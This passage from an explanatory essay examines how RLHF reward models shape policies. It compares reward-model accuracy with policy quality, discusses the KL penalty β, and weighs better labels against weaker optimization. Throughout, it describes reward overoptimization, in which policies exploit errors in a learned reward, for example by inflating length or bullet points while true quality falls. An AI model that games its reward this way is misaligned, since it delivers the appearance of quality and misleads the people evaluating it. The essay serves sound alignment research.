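If label quality mattered most, we might expect the most accurate reward models to produce the best policies. This holds well for best-of-n sampling. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested how accurately 113 reward models picked the best of four answers. This accuracy had a correlation of 0.87 with performance when they picked the best of 16 answers on tasks such as mathematics and coding.

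The relationship between reward model test scores and policy quality was much weaker for PPO. An 8-billion-parameter model was trained against 17 of the reward models at β = 0.05. The worst reward models produced worse policies, but those with test scores from 49.8 to 68.5 produced policies of similar quality. Some high-scoring reward models failed to improve the policy at all, particularly those trained from a different starting model than the policy. Lowering β to 0.0325 did not close this gap.

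For each reward model, Malik and colleagues report the best intermediate checkpoint across several training settings. This would hide much of the overoptimization that a worse reward model causes in a longer run. Their result may mean that moderately accurate reward models are good enough if developers stop training at the right time.

In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain why accuracy can be a poor guide. Accuracy measures how often a reward model ranks two answers correctly, but training also depends on how far apart the model scores the policy's own answers. They prove that the time needed for a given improvement has a lower bound proportional to the variance of those scores raised to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance to an eighth doubles the bound.

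They tested this with a 2.8-billion-parameter policy and several reward models, including an artificial one that ranked every pair correctly but gave all answers similar scores. Training against it raised true quality more slowly than training against much less accurate reward models. After one pass through the training prompts, the gain in true quality correlated at 0.83 with reward variance, −0.40 with accuracy, and 0.94 with the average of the two. These correlations come from only a few reward models and depend heavily on the artificial one, so they don't mean that accuracy is harmful.

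Low reward variance slows the policy's movement, much as a higher KL coefficient β would, while an inaccurate reward model moves the policy in a worse direction. Consistent with this, Razin and colleagues found that true quality leveled off sooner, and sometimes fell, when they trained long enough against an imperfect reward model. More accurate reward models generally reached a given level of quality with less KL divergence.

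Later comparisons show that a reward model's accuracy on some benchmarks predicts policy performance better than its accuracy on others. *R-Align* (2026) trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy with two reward models that had similar benchmark accuracy. The learned reward rose in both runs, but one policy's performance collapsed. *Evaluating and Improving Cultural Awareness of Reward Models for LLM Alignment* (2025) trained policies against 17 reward models. Accuracy on one multilingual benchmark explained less than 10% of the variation in policy performance, while accuracy on the paper's own benchmark explained more than 60%.

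A reward model's accuracy on biased labels can be misleading about its bias. If the test labels favor longer responses, the model can gain accuracy by favoring them too. When Singhal and colleagues balanced the Stack Exchange labels, the reward model's accuracy fell from 70% to 61.9%, but the policy trained on it won more comparisons.

### The case for better labels

A policy trained with a high β keeps more of its original style and mistakes. Of the two remedies, only better labels can reduce a stylistic trait while preserving the gain in quality. According to Shapira and colleagues, optimization can amplify a bias but does not create it, so the source must lie in the learned reward.

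The Stack Exchange experiment is the best evidence for this view, since changing the labels made answers both much shorter and better. The noise experiments also show that a stronger penalty can't restore information about quality that the labels lack. Better labels remain useful if a developer later trains for longer, whereas a β that works for one run may be too low for a longer one.

The argument for improving labels is strongest when the biased trait is known and raters favor it heavily. If raters choose bulleted answers 65% of the time but would choose them only 52% of the time with longer to check the facts, the extra time would reduce the reward gap from 0.62 to 0.08. To get the same effect by weakening optimization, β would have to be almost eight times as high, which would weaken the pressure toward correct answers proportionally.

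### The case for weaker optimization

Labels may never be clean enough for very strong optimization. Suppose a developer wants bullets to rise from 20% to no more than 25% of answers. At β = 0.1, raters can favor bullets by at most 0.7 percentage points. At β = 0.01, the limit is about 0.07 points, and distinguishing a preference that small from zero would take roughly two million independent labels. The developer would have to repeat this measurement for every trait that might matter.

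Weaker optimization also limits traits that nobody has thought to measure. A developer who didn't know that a reward favored goblins could not have asked raters to stop favoring them, but a higher β would still have slowed their spread. Correcting a known bias also carries risks. Lamparth and colleagues found that a length penalty made a policy less accurate.

The 2022 scaling experiments provide the strongest evidence that optimization strength matters, because overoptimization occurred even though the labels had no errors. In the paper on behavior-supported regularization, PPO had improved a policy in human evaluations after 79 steps but had severely damaged it by step 158, although the learned reward kept rising. Stopping that run halfway would have prevented the damage without new labels.

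Reducing optimization strength is also easy. Lambert describes the KL penalty as the main practical way to limit overoptimization, and developers can often get a similar effect by choosing an earlier checkpoint. He notes that the OLMo 3 developers released a checkpoint that scored better in mathematics, coding and reasoning instead of the ones that did best on chat tests with AI judges.

### Where the split between ratio and distance fails

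The simple argument assumes that the reward favors style and quality in the same ratio however far the policy moves. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give a version of this in which the learned reward is true quality plus an independent error, both following bell curves. True quality then accounts for a fixed share of any gain in the learned reward:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{quality}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{error})}$$

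If the error's standard deviation is half that of quality, 80% of the gain in learned reward is a real gain in quality. In this model, more optimization always improves true quality, though by less than the learned reward increases. Gold scores have been observed to fall, so something outside this model must happen as the policy moves further from its starting point.

The reward model may have to score answers unlike those it was trained on. For example, longer answers might be better throughout the training data, so the reward model keeps rewarding length beyond the point where it helps. The ratio of style to quality then gets worse as answers move further from the training data, and optimization strength affects both the ratio and that distance. The ratio can also improve, for example if the reward model's preference for length levels off after 100 tokens.

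Weak optimization can also favor style. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) studied DPO and related methods and found that smaller models, and models with smaller KL budgets, relied more on simple features such as length. Lambert's intuition is that reinforcement learning improves whichever objective is easiest to improve. If adding words is easier than learning facts, a short or tightly constrained run could mostly change length. A higher β would then reduce quality gains more than the formula predicts, and style would account for a larger share of the change.

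The training method also matters, because online training can exploit a fixed reward more than offline training does. The experiments with bold text suggest this, although their online runs were also less constrained.

Labels also affect how far a policy can safely move. Razin and colleagues compared reward models trained on the policy's own answers with ones trained on other models' answers. Those trained on the policy's own answers ranked its answers correctly 66.0% of the time and other models' answers 63.0% of the time. Those trained on other models' answers ranked the policy's answers correctly 58.7% of the time and other models' answers 76.2% of the time. Reward models that were accurate only on other models' answers tended to work poorly for training and to cause overoptimization. Label quality therefore depends partly on which answers the raters see, and the relevant answers change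 as training proceeds.

Developers can collect new labels during training and refit the reward model. Gao, Schulman and Hilton estimate that splitting a run into $k$ such rounds would add $b\,s\log k$ to the final gold score, if the constants stay the same and the distances $s$ add across rounds. The improvement comes from correcting the reward model's errors on the policy's newer answers. But if 55% of raters prefer bullets in every round, the new labels will carry the same preference, and the policy will keep moving toward bullets.
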